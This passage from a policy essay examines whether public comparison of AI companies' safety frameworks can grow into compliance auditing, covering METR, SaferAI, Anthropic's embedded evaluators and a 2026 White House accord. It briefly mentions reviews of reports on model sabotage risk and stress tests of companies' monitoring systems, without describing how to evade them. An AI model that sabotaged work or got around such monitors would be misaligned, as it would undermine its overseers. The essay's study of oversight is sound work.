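Finally, the people who rely on the promise have to receive the conclusion, the scope of the work, and any failures. Desai warns that customers might mistake a favorable but narrow report for a broader endorsement.

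The table applies these requirements to the main comparisons and to METR's two assessments with private access.

| Assessment | Rule a company can fail | Internal evidence | Independence | Stated confidence | Published conclusion on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | No, it records whether a passage exists | None | METR helped invent the practice | A warning that it may have missed passages | None |
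| SaferAI's scores | Only for wording | None | SaferAI helped write one of the twelve frameworks | Reasons for every score, but no confidence level | None |
| AI Safety Index | For a few promises | Unverified survey answers | The publisher campaigns on AI risk | None, and individual grades are confidential | Grades, with occasional remarks on broken promises |
| METR's four-company pilot | No, METR assessed risk | Yes | Companies could leave silently | Verbal, such as "plausibly" | None |
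| METR's November review of Anthropic | Yes, for one threshold | Extensive | Anthropic granted the access and could redact | Verbal, again "plausible" | On the threshold, but not on the duties that follow from it |

The three comparisons based on public material lack the evidence an audit would need, however carefully their raters work. The one exception is the Index's work on whistleblowing.

METR has been moving toward the kind of evidence an auditor uses. In October 2025 it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its report with and without redactions. The following May, METR published a more critical review, of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker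 model, automating research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion".

This is good evidence that METR will publicly criticize a company it relies on for access. But METR was reviewing the quality of an argument. A compliance auditor would check whether Anthropic finished the same document on time, covered every model its policy names, and shared it with everyone the policy requires.

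### An audit test for two real promises

Anthropic's rule on when to test, from version 2.2 of its framework, is a fairly firm promise. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. An auditor could still apply it to the period when it was in force, with a test like this:

1. Fix the period under review and confirm from the dated versions of the policy that the rule applied throughout.
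2. Build a list of all training runs from computing and billing records, without relying on the safety team's own list.
3. For each resulting model, recalculate effective compute relative to the last model that had a comprehensive assessment, and count the months of accumulated improvements.
4. For every model past either limit, look for a comprehensive assessment with a date and a named author.
5. Report each model without one as a failure.

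Step 3 would probably cause the most argument. Effective compute is roughly the raw computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new model used 2.5 times as much raw computing as the last assessed one, and better algorithms made each unit of computing worth 1.7 times as much, the increase is 2.5 × 1.7 = 4.25, and Anthropic has to run the assessment. If the algorithmic gain was only 1.5, the increase is 3.75 and it does not. The auditor would therefore need to know how Anthropic estimated that gain, and preferably whether it did so before or after it knew which estimates would trigger an assessment. Even so, both sides know what would count as a failure, and the six-month limit gives the auditor a second check that doesn't depend on the estimate.

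Google DeepMind changed its promise about the written case for a model's safety from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary", so the promise works very differently. If red-teamers discovered a serious new way around a model's safeguards after its release, an auditor could find any of three things in the records.

| What the records show | Under "will be updated" | Under "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
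|---|---|---|
| Staff revised the safety case | Kept | Kept |
| Staff discussed the attack and left the case alone | Broken | Kept |
| Nobody considered whether the attack mattered | Broken | Kept |

No records could show non-compliance with anything in the right-hand column. An auditor might object that "if deemed necessary", in the last row, implies that somebody has to consider whether an update is necessary. Google DeepMind could truthfully answer that nobody deemed one necessary. The auditor could still describe what happened, and readers might find the description alarming, but it would not be a finding of non-compliance.

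The company could fix this by promising that a named official will decide within 30 days of any serious new attack whether to revise the safety case, and will write down the reasons. The official could still decide against a revision, but an auditor could check that the official made the decision.

Firm wording doesn't guarantee that a commitment can be tested either. An auditor could fail OpenAI for deploying a model at its High threshold for biology with no safeguards, but would struggle to fail it for weak safeguards, because the safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

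### What developers promised about outside audits

Some developers have promised to involve external auditors, and SaferAI graded those promises. It gave 90% to G42, whose framework it had helped write, 75% to Anthropic and 50% to OpenAI.

Anthropic's 75% was for its planned outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. This is close to a compliance audit, but its purpose is narrow. A procedural reviewer can confirm that staff wrote a capability assessment and that the right executive signed it, without judging whether the assessment was correct. Procedural review is a sensible place to start because someone with ordinary audit skills could do it and the answers would be fairly clear.

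G42, Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published any such review. A company could have commissioned one and kept the result private, so this doesn't prove that any of them broke a promise. But without a published review, the public has gained nothing from the promises so far, and G42's score of 90% on this criterion reflects only what it has said it will do.

Of the published work, METR's comes closest to compliance auditing. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, stress tests of companies' monitoring systems, and pre-release tests of models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. None of these is a compliance audit, and METR doesn't present them as such.

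METR has disclaimed the role of auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not intended "to claim to have audited anything". METR said its top priority was developing the science of evaluations, and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at that. It hoped to build methods that governments, companies' internal teams or other third parties could use. The statement predates METR's deeper access to Anthropic, but it is a reason not to think of METR as the industry's auditor.

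### Reasons to expect comparison to lead there

The best argument that comparison can lead to compliance auditing is that an audit needs criteria, and the organizations comparing frameworks have already drafted many of them. An auditor could turn SaferAI's 65 criteria into audit questions with moderate effort. For example, where SaferAI asks whether a developer commits to monitoring its safeguards after release, an auditor would ask when the company last did so, what it found and what it changed. The auditor would first need to establish what the rule was on a given day, and METR's index of dated versions helps with that.

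Comparison also shows which promises are untestable before anyone pays an auditor to find out. This could be useful in California, where regulators are still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. It lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the choices facing California. A regulator could answer that question by asking developers to tighten the provisions that SaferAI marked down for discretionary wording.

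There is less evidence that public grading alone makes developers' promises firmer. xAI and Google DeepMind made several promises vaguer while SaferAI was studying their frameworks. They may have done so before they knew their grades, so this doesn't show that public grading fails. But cases of promises becoming firmer after a bad grade are hard to find, and we would expect a few if comparison embarrassed developers into writing auditable frameworks.

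One argument is that comparison leads to auditing by training people who know the frameworks in detail. METR catalogued frameworks in 2024, reviewed a company's risk report in 2025, assessed four companies in early 2026 and placed staff inside Anthropic that October. This history seems to fit the argument, but METR was testing models before it published any catalogue, and its access to Anthropic probably owes much more to that technical work. SaferAI is a better test because it has done the most detailed grading of framework text and doesn't regularly test models. Anthropic hasn't named it as one of its evaluators.

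### Reasons to doubt it

Comparing frameworks and auditing compliance take largely different skills. People who compare frameworks learn to notice changes in wording, such as "will" becoming "may", while auditors learn to notice that a log has a gap, that a manager signed an approval after the event, or that a company tested a different version of the model from the one it released. Desai draws a similar line between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to assess governance, controls and supporting evidence. She thinks an AI audit needs both and that neither group is automatically qualified to do all of it.

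Professional auditors may therefore start auditing AI before AI specialists do. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The offering is aimed at businesses that sell or use agents and doesn't cover a developer's promises about catastrophic risk, but it is a way to develop AI auditing without comparing frameworks.

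A more awkward problem is self-review, in which an auditor judges its own earlier work. METR advises developers on their frameworks, and SaferAI has helped write one. How much this matters depends on what they would be auditing. If METR checks whether a company ran a test on the promised date, it makes little difference who suggested the promise, because the records will usually show whether the test was run on time. If METR has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, its past advice becomes a serious conflict of interest. For example, if METR's staff found a hole in a company's monitoring system and the company repaired it as they suggested, an unfavorable finding in a later METR audit of that system would partly be a criticism of METR's own advice.

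The third difficulty is that a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily. SaferAI needs no company's permission to grade a published framework, so it is freer to criticize than an auditor who depends on private access. An organization that does both may find it harder to publish a harsh comparison of five companies when it has staff working inside one of them and hopes to gain access to the other four.

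These points suggest that comparing frameworks prepares an organization well to write an audit's criteria, but much less well to carry out the audit. Organizations that compare frameworks could reasonably draft the criteria and have a different organization apply them.

### METR's ties and size

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies give embedded evaluators, "such as METR", access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The harshest attack on METR's suitability came four days later in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which answers "No." Its main objections concern independence, staffing, money and authority.

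Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some staff from AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people with whom they have close personal relationships. Curi (2026) has since reported, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

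AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. This is true, and METR isn't the only organization with conflicts of interest. By the time Singer and colleagues published their advice on SB 53, one of its writers had moved to the California office that receives companies' reports under the law and another to Anthropic, while one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. But conflicts can still do harm even if they are common in a small field. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, and the cost seems small relative to what METR would gain.

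Gyges objects that METR has too few staff. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. This objection has held up well. Anthropic now hosts six METR employees, roughly a sixth of that staff. If all twelve developers with frameworks hosted a team of the same size, METR would need 72 people for this work alone. METR can afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, but it has found hiring hard.

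The financial objection is more mixed. Gyges points out that the free use of models METR accepts from AI companies is worth a great deal of money. He also traces an indirect link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a RAND program that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but he admits that he can't prove it. The free model use is more relevant for an auditor, because METR needs it to do its work and Anthropic decides whether to supply it.

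Gyges's last objection is that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. He ranks this below his other objections, but it may matter most for a compliance audit. Personal ties could lead an evaluator to go easy on a company, but a company that can end the arrangement can avoid scrutiny even from a strict evaluator.

Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie", and he wrote before Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. Those terms answer some of his criticism. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material.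 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the embedded team works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see its material. Anthropic concedes that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. The arrangement remains voluntary, and Anthropic chose its own examiner.

### The demand for auditors in 2026

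California left mandatory audits out of SB 53, but Illinois lawmakers returned to outside auditing in SB 315. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enroll with the state. Mandatory audits and auditor registration would each achieve little alone, because any consultant could claim to be an auditor if there were no register, and no company would have to hire one if audits were optional. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and assess companies.

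Amodei's proposal would have embedded evaluators verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which is nearly the definition of compliance auditing. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once in September, and Sam Altman said that month that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October OpenAI had not yet presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

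In the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anthropic reportedly became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. The private interviews would be especially valuable to an auditor because staff are often the only people who know that a team skipped a step.

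On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on how the companies' models behave, internal teams that check that the controls work, third-party auditors that assess them independently, and an independent board committee that reviews the audit reports and enforces fixes. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

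Its signatories also agreed to outside assessment without settling who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor.

The timetable makes the problem worse. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. Companies will therefore choose auditors up to a month before settling the standards that auditors should hold them to. An auditor hired early could help make those standards testable, but it would then be auditing against rules it had helped write.

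### Who had the job by December 2026

Anthropic is the only developer known to have placed outside evaluators inside the company under these pledges. It sorts evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with access like an employee's and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. The table shows what each evaluator has to examine.

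| Evaluator | Hired or invited by | Position | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff working inside the company | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | Lowest tier of access | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
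| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Early stage | Model tests, attacks on safeguards, whether models behave as intended | More limited rights than METR's |
| Hugging Face | Anthropic | In talks | Not announced | Not announced |
| External auditors under the accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Due by 31 December | "Model safety" and internal controls | Reports go to a board committee |

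Faculty's appointment involves the most money and the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under professional standards and can lose their licenses. Anthropic writes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

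The accord's auditors are to examine controls set up under the accord, and the board committees will review compliance with it. A company's safety framework may overlap with those controls, but a report that found no problems with the controls wouldn't show that the company had kept its framework's promises on testing or halting. Six of the twelve developers with frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon, haven't signed the accord.

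That leaves METR's team at Anthropic as the best placed to conduct a real compliance audit. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", and METR may publish what it finds about the company's practices. The team has no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material, but an auditor could check most procedural promises without them. The wording of the policy may be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic mostly promises only to "strongly consider" a pause, so an evaluator would have no breach to report if the company considered one and decided against it.
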